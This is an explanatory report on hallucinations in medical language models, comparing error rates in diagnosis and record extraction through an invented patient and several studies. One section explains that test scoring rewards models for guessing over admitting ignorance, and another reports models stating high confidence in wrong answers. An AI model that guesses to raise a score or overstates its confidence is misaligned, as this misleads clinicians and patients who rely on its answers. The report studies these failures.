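# Hallucinations in medical AI: how error rates differ between diagnosis and extracting facts from records

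## What counts as a hallucination in medicine

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the text it was given. Doctors and patients use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft clinic notes, summarise records, explain test results and suggest diagnoses. In each of these tasks, the models sometimes invent or misread clinical facts, and researchers disagree about which task produces the most errors.

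According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, hallucination has no precise and universally accepted definition. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources but did not pool their results, in part because the sources defined hallucination differently. This report uses the word to mean content in a model's output that its source does not support or that is medically false. When a study uses another definition, the difference often affects its numbers.

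### One record, three requests

The following patient is invented.

- Man, 67. Aortic aneurysm repaired with a synthetic graft in 2015. Allergic to penicillin (rash).
- 3 May: starts daily ibuprofen for knee pain.
- 19 May: burning pain in the upper abdomen, worse at night.
- 27 May: black, tarry stools. No vomiting. Drinks no alcohol.
- 28 May: admitted to hospital. Pulse 108, blood pressure 102/64.
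- Blood tests: haemoglobin 84 g/L (normal 130–170), urea 15.2 mmol/L (2.5–7.8), creatinine 82 µmol/L (60–110).

An endoscopy the next day finds a bleeding ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the small bowel. The model has only the six lines above. A doctor makes three requests, similar to those Kim, Jeong and colleagues put to models about published hospital cases in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025).

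| Request | Model's answer | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List the events in order | Aneurysm repair in 2015. Abdominal pain from 3 May. Ibuprofen from 19 May. Black stools on 27 May. Admission on 28 May. | The ibuprofen came first and the pain sixteen days later. |
| Explain the blood results | Haemoglobin is low at 84 g/L, which fits blood loss. Urea is high at 15.2 mmol/L. A high urea always means that the kidneys are failing. | Digested blood also raises urea, and this patient's normal creatinine points away from kidney failure. |
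| Name the likely disease | Bleeding oesophageal varices. | These are swollen veins in the gullet, usually a result of liver disease. Nothing in the record suggests liver disease, and the patient has an ulcer. |

Listing the events is factual extraction, which means finding, ordering or restating facts in a text supplied to the model. The text contains everything needed for a correct answer, and a careful reader with no medical training could check it. The error still matters because swapping the dates makes ibuprofen look like a remedy for the abdominal pain, when it is probably the cause.

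The false sentence about urea is an error of factual recall, which means stating medical facts from training, without a source text. The record gives the urea level but doesn't explain what raises it. Naming the disease is diagnostic prediction, which means proposing one or more diseases to explain a patient's findings. Doctors usually start with a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, before settling on one. Varices belong on this man's list, though not near the top.

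These jobs overlap. To explain the blood results, a model has to copy 15.2 correctly, identify what raises urea, and connect the two to the black stools, which is a step towards a diagnosis. The laboratory request in the study by Kim and colleagues requires the same mix of steps, so an error on it does not by itself show that a model misread the record.

In medicine, "prediction" can mean identifying a disease the patient already has or forecasting what will happen to the patient. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) describes models that forecast by generating, for example, 100 possible futures for a patient and reporting the share in which the patient returns to hospital within 30 days. Such forecasts are a separate subject from diagnostic prediction.

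### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement between an output and its source, while factuality is agreement with the truth about the world or established medical knowledge. A sentence can have one without the other. Suppose an allergy clinic later gives the man penicillin under supervision and he has no reaction. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is then faithful to the record but false. "Ibuprofen can cause ulcers" is true, but it appears nowhere in the record's six lines, so it fails a strict check for faithfulness.

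The term has shifted from the first test towards the second. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers in machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers later used it for anything the document did not support, even if true, and many current authors use it for any fluent falsehood. The paper gives the example of a model that has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge might not.

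Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluator specify a reference for what is true, which part of it the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. When a model mentions an operation that is missing from a patient's record, the claim is false if the evaluator treats the record as complete. If the evaluator treats the record as partial, the claim is unknown and does not count as a hallucination under this definition, although a check for unsupported statements would still catch it.

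Doctors' own writing does poorly on a strict check of this kind. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts compared 100 doctor-written summaries with one section of the hospital record and marked 286 unsupported items, versus 114 in 100 model-written summaries. The doctors presumably knew things about their patients that the section left out, and a faithfulness test counts such details as unsupported even when they are true.

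Faithfulness is nonetheless more practical to measure, because a checker can compare the output with the record. *CuraView* (2026), a system for finding errors in discharge summaries, checks only faithfulness for that reason. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) combines the two tests, so a claim passes only if it is both grounded in the input and medically sound. The swapped dates and the false sentence about urea then receive the same label, and the resulting rate does not show whether a model misread the patient's record or got the medicine wrong.

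### Four kinds of error in a clinical note

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences of notes written by GPT-4, and sorted the unsupported ones into four types. For the invented patient, they might look like this:

- Fabrication, information with no evidence in the source: "Takes omeprazole 20 mg daily."
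- Wrong negation, the denial of a clinically relevant fact: "No known drug allergies."
- Wrong context, a mixing of unrelated topics: "Knee pain, worse at night." The abdominal pain was the one that grew worse at night.
- Invented cause, a causal link that the source does not state: "Black stools due to ibuprofen."

The same study separates minor errors from major ones, which could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The missing allergy is a major error because amoxicillin is a penicillin and a standard drug against *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium behind many ulcers. The knee pain error is probably minor. Clinicians often disagree about which errors are major. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in medical answers and asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether each error would change diagnosis or management. The two reviewers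 agreed on 81 of 117 errors.

### Hard cases

The ibuprofen sentence is an awkward example because it is very likely true. The record doesn't connect the drug to the bleeding, but most doctors would. Error rates can change greatly depending on how much inference of this kind is allowed. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check notes from 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. When the instructions were to flag anything not explicitly stated, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When the instructions allowed reasonable clinical inference and the checker could consult a medical knowledge base, the rate for the same notes was 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%. The team works for Augnito, a vendor of clinical documentation software, and wrote the second instructions to accept what clinicians accept,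 so the match with the human annotators is unsurprising, but the size of the drop is still informative.

A permissive rule can also let real fabrications through. The sample note in that paper gives a patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for fifteen years, but in the transcript the patient mentions only the years. Doctors and models also differ on what counts as a hallucination. In a check of citations for *MedAgent-R1* (2026), physicians accepted 82% of borderline one-step inferences, while GPT-5.5, acting as judge, accepted 68%. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests models that read Indian prescriptions. If a model supplies a drug's active ingredient when the page does not state it, the benchmark counts the answer as a fabrication only if the ingredient is wrong.

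Suppose the list of events leaves out the aneurysm repair. The remaining sentences are all faithful and true, but an aortic graft can wear through into the bowel and bleed, and a doctor who does not know about the graft may not order the scan that would show this. Leaving out the repair is an omission, which means that the output lacks relevant information from the source. Asgari and colleagues count omissions separately from hallucinations, while Farrow and colleagues and the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) classify critical omissions as hallucinations. Counting them separately is clearer, because every summary has to leave something out and people can disagree about what is relevant, whereas an invented drug is an error in a summary of any length.

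A wrong diagnosis can be reasonable. If the endoscopy had found no ulcer and a scan had shown the graft leaking into the bowel, "bleeding ulcer" would have been wrong, though many good doctors would have put it first. Kim and colleagues include incorrect diagnoses in their taxonomy as "diagnostic hallucination". Farrow and colleagues count a diagnosis that is incorrect "given the available information", which arguably excludes a reasonable guess. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses the word only for unsupported real-world facts and calls every other incorrect output an error. The wording of the answer also matters. "Probably a bleeding ulcer" would have been a sound reading of the evidence, while "the patient has a bleeding ulcer" would have been false. Evaluators who record only the name of the disease miss this difference.

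The reverse case is a correct diagnosis with an invented reason, such as "Bleeding duodenal ulcer, supported by the positive test for *Helicobacter pylori*" when nobody ran that test. An examiner who marks only the final diagnosis would give this answer full credit, and the patient may receive antibiotics for an infection that nobody has found. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, score factual grounding separately from the differential diagnosis and the final conclusion, so an answer like this can score well on its conclusion and badly on grounding.

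Even evaluators who agree on every case above can report different error rates, because they may count errors per sentence, note, answer or case. The model's explanation of the blood results has three sentences, one of them false, so its error rate is 33% by sentence and 100% by answer. A three-word diagnosis has an error rate of either 0% or 100% by both measures, and it makes fewer claims that could be false.

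### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

A language model writes in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes the result as a program that predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. After "allergic to" in a clinic note, "penicillin" is a likely continuation for almost any patient. Pasting a record into the request makes the output more likely to match the record but does not guarantee it.

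A model can write fluently and still get facts wrong because grammar and medical phrasing recur constantly in its training text, while many particular facts appear once or not at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that this produces errors even when the training text contains none. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise its score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same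 team, makes this argument again. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says the problem is not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

### Three views of where the errors fall

Kim and colleagues argue that diagnosis is less error-prone than extracting facts from records. Physicians reviewed answers from five models from 2024 and found fewer hallucinations in the diagnoses than in the timelines or the explanations of laboratory results. The researchers suggest that such models are relatively good at recognising disease patterns but weaker at extracting exact details and dates from text.

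Other evidence supports the opposite ranking, with fewer errors in extraction than in diagnosis. A model restating a record can copy the right answer from it, whereas a diagnosis requires inferring something the record doesn't state. Asgari and colleagues found a low error rate in GPT-4's notes, which fits this view.

A third possibility is that the hallucination rate depends more on the test than on the task. Changing whether omissions count, how much inference the checker allows, or the unit of counting could be enough to reverse a ranking. This view is compatible with either of the others, because one kind of task could still be harder for the models even if most published comparisons were artefacts of their scoring.

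## The case that diagnosis is the less error-prone task

Kim and colleagues' view that models recognise diseases better than they extract facts is plausible partly because the evidence for a disease is usually redundant. In the invented patient, the black stools, the low haemoglobin, the raised urea with a normal creatinine and the daily ibuprofen all suggest a bleeding ulcer. A model that gets the starting date of the ibuprofen wrong can still name the ulcer, because the other clues are enough. But the record gives each date only once, so a model that copies one wrongly can't correct it from other clues or from medical knowledge. Training also helps less with dates, because medical texts describe the typical ulcer many times, while only this man's record contains the date he started ibuprofen, 3 May.

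If this view is right, a doctor who scrutinises a model's diagnosis and skims its summary of the record is checking the wrong thing.

### Twenty cases, five models

For a preprint posted on 3 March 2025, Kim and colleagues took 20 cases from the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which doctors present a difficult case, discuss the possible diagnoses and then reveal the correct one. The cases cover many specialties and date from November 2000 to November 2018, before the Covid-19 pandemic. The team chose each case to challenge the models, for example with detailed laboratory results or a complex differential diagnosis.

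The models were GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. All five date from 2024 and are now several generations old. They received three requests:

- "Order the key events chronologically and identify temporal relationships between symptoms and interventions."
- Analyse the laboratory findings and explain what they mean for the patient's symptoms.
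- Say what the possible diagnosis would be, given the case presentation, the laboratory data and the images.

Seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent clinical expertise, including a geriatrician and an ear, nose and throat specialist, reviewed the answers independently. They worked in a web tool that also displayed the case, where they highlighted a passage, chose a type of hallucination from a list (such as an unsupported condition, medication, procedure or time) and assigned a risk level from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). The team adapted the risk scale from Asgari and colleagues. Annotators could consult outside references such as PubMed, a database of medical papers.

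| Model | Chronological ordering | Laboratory data | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.0% | 12.3% | not stated in the text |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.0% or 2.25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |

These hallucination rates come from the paper's March 2025 version. The November 2025 revision, which has a slightly different title, adds an audit in which physicians traced most of the remaining errors to faulty causal or temporal reasoning.

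The individual errors Kim and colleagues describe fit their view fairly well. The timelines were generally correct but had serious gaps. In a case of opioid use disorder, the timeline left out the patient's history of taking oxycodone and cocaine. In a case of coronary artery dissection, a tear in an artery that supplies the heart, it left out treatment with the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. A third timeline listed simultaneous events as if they had happened one after another. The laboratory explanations covered most results but often missed the important abnormal ones. In one cancer case, the answer did not mention a very high lactate, a sign that the patient's tissues were short of oxygen.

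The diagnoses had milder faults. The models usually identified the main candidates but sometimes missed a less obvious one, such as oesophageal spasm in the coronary dissection case. That omission matters less to a doctor than a missing lactate result in a laboratory summary.

### Do the rates support the claim?

Kim and colleagues write that diagnosis had the lowest hallucination rates across all five models, but GPT-4o hallucinated more in its diagnoses (22.0%) than in its explanations of laboratory results (18.7%). GPT-4o also had by far the most errors to compare.

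GPT-4o makes enough errors to change the average. Across the four models with a stated rate for every task, the mean rate is 6.9% for chronological ordering, 5.8% for diagnosis and 5.4% for laboratory data. Diagnosis ranks second even with the lower of the two figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averages over four models are crude, and GPT-4o dominates these, but a general advantage for diagnosis ought to be visible in the model that makes the most mistakes.

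The diagnosis rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash is one of the few figures that could decide the question, but it is uncertain. Kim and colleagues write that GPT-4o's rate of 22.0% was "marginally lower" than Gemini's rate of 2.25%, although 22.0% is the higher figure. They add that the output logs and the chart may not match and that the figure needs further investigation. A paragraph later they put Gemini's rate at 1.0%. If 2.25% is correct, Gemini did equally well on all three tasks. A misplaced decimal point may have turned 22.5% into 2.25%, which would explain "marginally lower" and make diagnosis Gemini's worst task by a wide margin. That is only a guess, and it conflicts with the range of 0% to 22% that the team gives for diagnosis elsewhere.

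Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 do follow the predicted order, but their rates differ across tasks by half a percentage point or less. A rate of 0.25% is one in 400, so differences this small may come down to one or two highlighted passages. (It cannot be a share of the 20 cases, because one case in 20 is 5%.)

The two scores of 0% are also weaker evidence than they look. If Claude gave one diagnostic answer for each of the 20 cases, a score of 0% can't rule out a true hallucination rate of 10%. Even a model that hallucinated in 14% of such answers would have about a 5% chance of giving 20 answers without a hallucination (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

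The gap between models is also odd. GPT-4o's rate for timelines is nearly a hundred times o1's, although OpenAI released both in 2024 and both worked from the same cases. Perhaps o1 was that much better, but the gap could also arise if annotators checked some outputs more thoroughly than others. That would make comparisons between tasks less reliable too.

The claim that diagnosis is less error-prone holds up better if the laboratory task is excluded. That task tests more than extraction, and models didn't perform consistently across the two supposedly factual tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much worse on laboratory data than on timelines, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Every model with a stated diagnosis rate hallucinated at least as often in its timelines as in its diagnoses. The gaps are 2.6 points for GPT-4o, at most 1.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.5 for Claude and 0.25 for o1. The direction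 is consistent, but the effect is small and comes from 20 cases.

### What the annotators marked

Kim and colleagues reproduce one annotated timeline in enough detail to show what went into these rates. GPT-4o wrote it about a man who came to hospital with bruises, bleeding gums and two missing teeth after months of worsening leg weakness. The timeline starts eight months before his admission and leaves out his gastric bypass six years earlier, an operation that reroutes food past most of the stomach.

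One annotator called the missing operation a crucial omission because the operation contributes significantly to the diagnosis. Another objected to the handling of two earlier doctor visits but said the content was otherwise accurate. The third marked findings from the clinic and the emergency department that appeared at the wrong points in the timeline.

Under the definitions used here, the missing bypass is an omission, not a hallucination. Counting such omissions as hallucinations probably raises the rates for timelines more than for diagnoses. A case that unfolds over months contains dozens of events that a summary might drop, and an annotator with the record open can notice each absence. In the diagnosis task, the model only has to say what the diagnosis might be, so an answer that names a few plausible diseases is hard to fault. A differential diagnosis can also be incomplete, as the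 missing oesophageal spasm shows, but it has fewer items to leave out.

We can't tell from the published rates how many of the marked errors were omissions, but Kim and colleagues' descriptions suggest that there were many. Their main examples of errors on factual tasks include the missing drug history, the missing heart drug and the missing lactate. Leaving out a high lactate is an important failure. But the surprising claim is that models misstate the record more often than they misdiagnose, and frequent omissions from summaries would not establish that.

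The annotators also disagreed a great deal. The team measured their agreement with an index similar to the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two annotators share by the number of different labels they used between them. If one annotator marks errors A and B and another marks B and C, they share one label out of three and score 0.33. Complete agreement scores 1. Averaged over pairs of annotators, cases and models, the index was 0.272 for the type of hallucination and 0.347 for the level of risk. In the gastric bypass example, the three annotators assigned three different types, so on those marks every pair would score 0.

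Kim and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate and defend it. They argue that assessing a summary of a complicated case takes clinical judgement, because an annotator has to decide both whether a detail is missing or misplaced and whether that matters. They also note that they gave the annotators written definitions and examples, and stayed in contact with them to resolve doubtful cases. They conclude that the agreement is good enough to identify systematic patterns in the models' errors, though it falls well short of consensus.

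This is a reasonable defence of the large differences. If annotators disagree at random, the noise should hide a difference between tasks more often than it creates one, so poor agreement alone doesn't refute the ranking, though it does make differences of half a point meaningless. The defence also depends on disagreement affecting the tasks equally, which there is some reason to doubt. The web tool displayed the published diagnosis, so annotators could compare a proposed disease with a known answer. Timelines have no such answer, so annotators had to decide for themselves which events to include.

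### Old cases with published answers

When the team tested the models, the cases had been public for at least six years, and some for more than twenty. The models' training text may well include these articles, or discussions of them by doctors and students. A model could then name the disease from memory rather than infer it from the patient's findings.

Memorisation would help with diagnosis far more than with timelines. A model that had memorised a published case could recall the diagnosis, which the prompt leaves out. It would gain little when writing a timeline, because that prompt already includes the text of the case. Nobody has shown that the five models had memorised these 20 cases, but if they had, it would bias the study towards the view that diagnosis is less error-prone. A better test would use cases published after the models' training ended.

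### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Later studies leave little doubt that language models can be very good at diagnosis. The most striking result comes from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The panel ranks the three most likely diseases and picks the tests that would best distinguish them. One member argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. After each round of debate, the system asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

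In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested an early version. They turned 304 cases from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series, published between 2017 and 2025, into simulated consultations. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and releases a finding only when the system requests it. A third model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. To guard against memorisation, the team kept the 56 most recent cases hidden during development, and many of these appeared after the models' training had ended.

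*Science* published the full study on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, was right in about 83% of the 304 cases, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. GPT-5 without the panel was right in 78.9%. Physicians were right in about 36% when they could look things up and 22% when they could not. On a separate set of 325 emergency patients, the system scored about 80% and physicians 47%.

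The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage, because they were mainly general practitioners and general internists working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Even so, 83% is a very high score on cases chosen for their difficulty.

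Another *Science* study had a similar result. In it, o1 consistently outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real cases from an emergency department, according to a summary in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The same model had a 0% hallucination rate for diagnosis in the study by Kim and colleagues.

One of the *Science* paper's examples is a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to DoNews, GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disorders, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had once had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. The patient closely resembles the man in Kim and colleagues' annotated timeline and may be the same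 person, since both teams drew on the same series and their date ranges overlap. If so, the bypass that GPT-4o dropped from its timeline was one of the main clues to scurvy, and a doctor who relied on that timeline could easily have missed the disease.

### Why accuracy is not a hallucination rate

It would be tempting to read 83% correct as 17% hallucinated. The two figures measure different things, and the difference runs both ways.

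The judge scores only the system's final diagnosis, so an invented reason for a correct diagnosis does not lower the score. A diagnosis with a secondary part missing or slightly wrong can still score 4, as long as the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

A wrong diagnosis is also not necessarily a hallucination. The physicians who could look things up were wrong in about 64% of the difficult cases, but nobody would say they hallucinated every time. At least some of the model's errors should be judged the same way.

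GPT-4o's results show how far a model's rate of wrong diagnoses can differ from its hallucination rate. In the 2025 tests by Nori and colleagues, it reached the right diagnosis in 49.3% of cases and so missed about half. Kim and colleagues' annotators found a hallucination rate of 22.0% in its diagnoses. Some of that gap must come from the set-up, since Nori and colleagues' test makes a model request each finding and Kim and colleagues supplied the case, but neither rate could have been inferred from the other.

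The Microsoft benchmark would also be awkward to use for measuring faithfulness, because part of each record is invented. When a system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper generates a realistic result without disclosing that it is synthetic. The team had first tried the reply "Not Available", but this revealed which tests were off the expected diagnostic path. Because the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, its synthetic results might have hinted at the answer. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as potentially problematic and decided that none had revealed the answer. The project page for the published benchmark, *SDBench*, lists the same synthetic results and the same scoring rule. The design is sensible for testing diagnosis, but anyone measuring faithfulness would need to compare a system's statements with the gatekeeper's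 replies rather than the published case.

Diagnoses are at least easier to grade. When Microsoft's physicians graded 56 of MAI-DxO's answers, their verdicts agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For 56 diagnoses made by humans, kappa was 0.87. These figures are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' index, but they suggest that graders can agree fairly consistently on whether a diagnosis is right. Kim and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, often could not agree on what was wrong with a timeline.

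### The claim about exact facts

High diagnostic accuracy supports only half of Kim and colleagues' view. The other half, that models are worse at exact facts, is slightly at odds with the Microsoft study, because a system that names the right disease in 83% of hard cases must be reading most of the findings correctly. But the gatekeeper gives the system those findings a few at a time in plain language, and reading them that way is much easier than finding them in a long record.

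Some recent support for this half of the case comes from cardiology. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed statements that an automated checker had flagged in answers about the European Society of Cardiology's treatment guidelines. They confirmed 59 hallucinations, of which 25 involved a wrong numerical threshold and another eight gave the wrong class or level for a recommendation. Most of the errors were near misses that had the right general idea but the wrong number or grade, much as the pattern-recognition argument would predict.

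However, guidelines are full of numbers, so if four in ten statements in the answers contained a threshold, four in ten errors would involve thresholds even if models were no worse at numbers than at anything else. The audit also covers questions about guidelines, not patients' records, and includes no diagnostic task for comparison. In late 2024, Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 professionals, 23 of them physicians, who mentioned hallucinations in patient diagnostics 15 times and in summaries of health records only four times. This is not strong evidence against the team's view, because these counts also don't adjust for how often people used a model for each purpose, and respondents may have asked for far more diagnoses than summaries.

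## The case that reading the record is the less error-prone task

On the opposite view, extracting facts is less error-prone than diagnosis because the model can copy the answer from the record. A model asked about the invented patient's allergies only has to find and repeat the words "allergic to penicillin (rash)", but to diagnose his ulcer it has to infer a condition that none of the six lines names.

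Diagnosis also depends on reading. A model can't weigh a haemoglobin of 84 g/L unless it reads the number correctly, so a diagnosis seems to inherit every reading error and then add errors of its own. If a diagnosis needs five facts and the model reads each one correctly 98% of the time, it will have all five right only about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90) before it does any reasoning. The counterargument is that a diagnosis rarely needs all five because the clues overlap, so the two sides partly disagree about how much the clues overlap in real cases. The argument that diagnosis inherits reading errors is strongest when a single finding decides the case, as the aortic graft would if it were leaking into the bowel.

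### Two thousand questions about radiology reports

The most direct test comes from Yonsei University in Seoul. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) asked ten questions about each of 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. Each question represented one of ten types that patients ask, which the researchers identified from 200 posts on a Reddit forum where people seek medical advice. GPT-4o adapted the question types to each report by inserting terms from it, and the researchers reviewed all 2,000 questions.

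GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered every question twice, once with the report alone and once with details such as the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added, which made 12,000 answers. Because the models had to pick out the relevant passages of the report before answering, the team regards the results as an upper bound on what these models would do in ordinary use.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. It gave a 3 to accurate and comprehensive answers, a 2 to ambiguous or incomplete ones, and a 1 to those that were inaccurate or contained a clinically significant error. This table counts only answers graded 3 as accurate, and its last column combines the results for the three models.

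| Type of question | Grok 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminology | 98.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Anatomy | 98.2% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Incidental or primary finding | 97.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Recommendation and follow-up | 95.8% | 96.5% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Clinical significance and prognosis | 93.0% | 94.8% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
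| Measurement | 93.0% | 91.5% | 87.2% | 90.6% |
| Severity, stage or grade | 94.8% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| Overview of the report | 95.2% | 88.5% | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Detail of a finding | 91.5% | 89.2% | 68.5% | 83.1% |
| Diagnostic confidence | 92.0% | 92.5% | 62.3% | 82.3% |

Shin and colleagues had predicted that models would do better on factual questions than on interpretive ones, and the results in the top and bottom rows fit that prediction. The models explained terms almost perfectly but got nearly one in five questions about diagnostic confidence (how certain a diagnosis is) wrong.

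GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the three models, accounts for much of that gap. Terminology scores 16 points higher than diagnostic confidence across all three models, but only 6 points higher for Grok and Claude. GPT-4o mini's errors on diagnostic confidence were mostly omissions, which are not hallucinations under this report's definition. It left out information in 30.2% of those answers, compared with 0.2% for Grok and 1.0% for Claude, and misinterpreted the medical report in 18.8%.

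### Which of these questions test reading?

The larger difficulty is that "factual" here does not mean "copied from the record". Explaining a term mainly requires recalling facts, so the 98.1% does not measure reading. The nearest thing to factual extraction is the question that asks where a finding is, how big it is and what it looks like. Shin and colleagues class that question as interpretive, and it has the second-worst score in the table.

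The gap disappears if the rows are sorted differently. Questions about anatomy, measurement and the detail of a finding all seem to ask for something a report would normally state, and together the models answered 90.1% of them accurately. They answered 91.0% accurately across the five types that seem to need the most judgement (clinical significance, diagnostic confidence, incidental or primary finding, recommendation, and severity). This sorting is also debatable, because many radiology reports state a severity or recommend a follow-up scan, and a model could copy either. But a gap that disappears under a reasonable change of categories is weak evidence for a general rule about reading and interpretation.

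The team defined hallucinations as findings, diagnoses or medical facts absent from the report. All three models hallucinated most often when asked about the detail of a finding. The rates were 12.2% of answers for GPT-4o mini, 7.5% for Claude and 6.8% for Grok.

There is a defence of the copying argument here. A patient may ask how big something is when the radiologist never recorded its size. The model then has nothing to copy, and a model that wants for an answer tends to supply a likely one. One published example fits this well. The question asked for the position, size and appearance of a fracture of the fourth rib, but the report did not confirm a fracture. Given the report alone, Grok correctly answered that it did not mention one. When the prompt also gave the patient's age as 87, Grok described how the fracture would heal and added that Medicare should cover the follow-up visits.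 (The paper prints this example under diagnostic confidence, although the wording follows its template for the detail of a finding. If that is more than a slip in one table, the two lowest rows may overlap.)

Other examples don't fit, because the report contained the answer. GPT-4o mini correctly defined an aneurysm in one answer but wrongly wrote in another that the report did not give its location. It also told a patient that there were "no serious fractures" when the report listed four broken ribs.

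The Medicare answer is an example of what the researchers call the metadata paradox, in which personal details distract a model from the report. The effect was small. Adding the details raised the odds of a less than accurate answer by 11%, and no single model's accuracy fell by more than 1.3 points. The researchers counted 317 answers out of 6,000 that got worse, 94 of them with hallucinations. Other answers must have improved, because GPT-4o mini got worse on 6.55% of questions while its overall accuracy fell only from 84.0% to 83.9%.

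### The judge and the radiologists

Three radiologists independently marked 1,200 of the answers without seeing Gemini's scores. They and a senior colleague then settled the final marks as a panel, with Gemini's reasons in front of them. Gemini agreed with the final marks 90.5% of the time, but a judge that gave every answer full marks would have agreed 97.2% of the time, because the panel gave full marks to 1,166 of the 1,200.

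Gemini marked down 121 of the answers, but the panel considered 99 of those fully accurate. About 97% of the answers in this sample were accurate by the panel's standard, compared with about 90% by Gemini's. The panel might therefore have accepted most of the answers counted as failures in the table. The comparison between types of question could still hold if Gemini was equally strict on all of them, but a strict marker probably finds more fault with an answer about uncertainty than with a definition.

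The same caution applies to the study's most alarming result. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and most of the answers that Gemini marked as clinically significant errors had a rating of 8 or more. The share was 100% for Grok, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 61.5% for Claude. The abstract gives 131 such errors while the percentages imply 146, but most were rated 8 or more on either count. In the sample that radiologists checked, they agreed with Gemini on only three of the 17 answers it had marked as clinically significant errors.

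The confidence ratings are useless as a warning, even if many of those errors were false alarms, because the models reported high confidence in nearly every answer. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69.2% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 on 84.0%. Among GPT-4o mini's high-confidence answers, 16.1% fell short of full marks, the same as its overall failure rate, so a patient would have gained nothing by trusting only those answers.

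### GPT-4's notes on 25 mock consultations

Asgari and colleagues offer better evidence that models can restate a source accurately. They produced a note from each of 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations under each of 18 set-ups, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Omissions were more common, with the notes leaving out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) when the doctors thought they should have been included.

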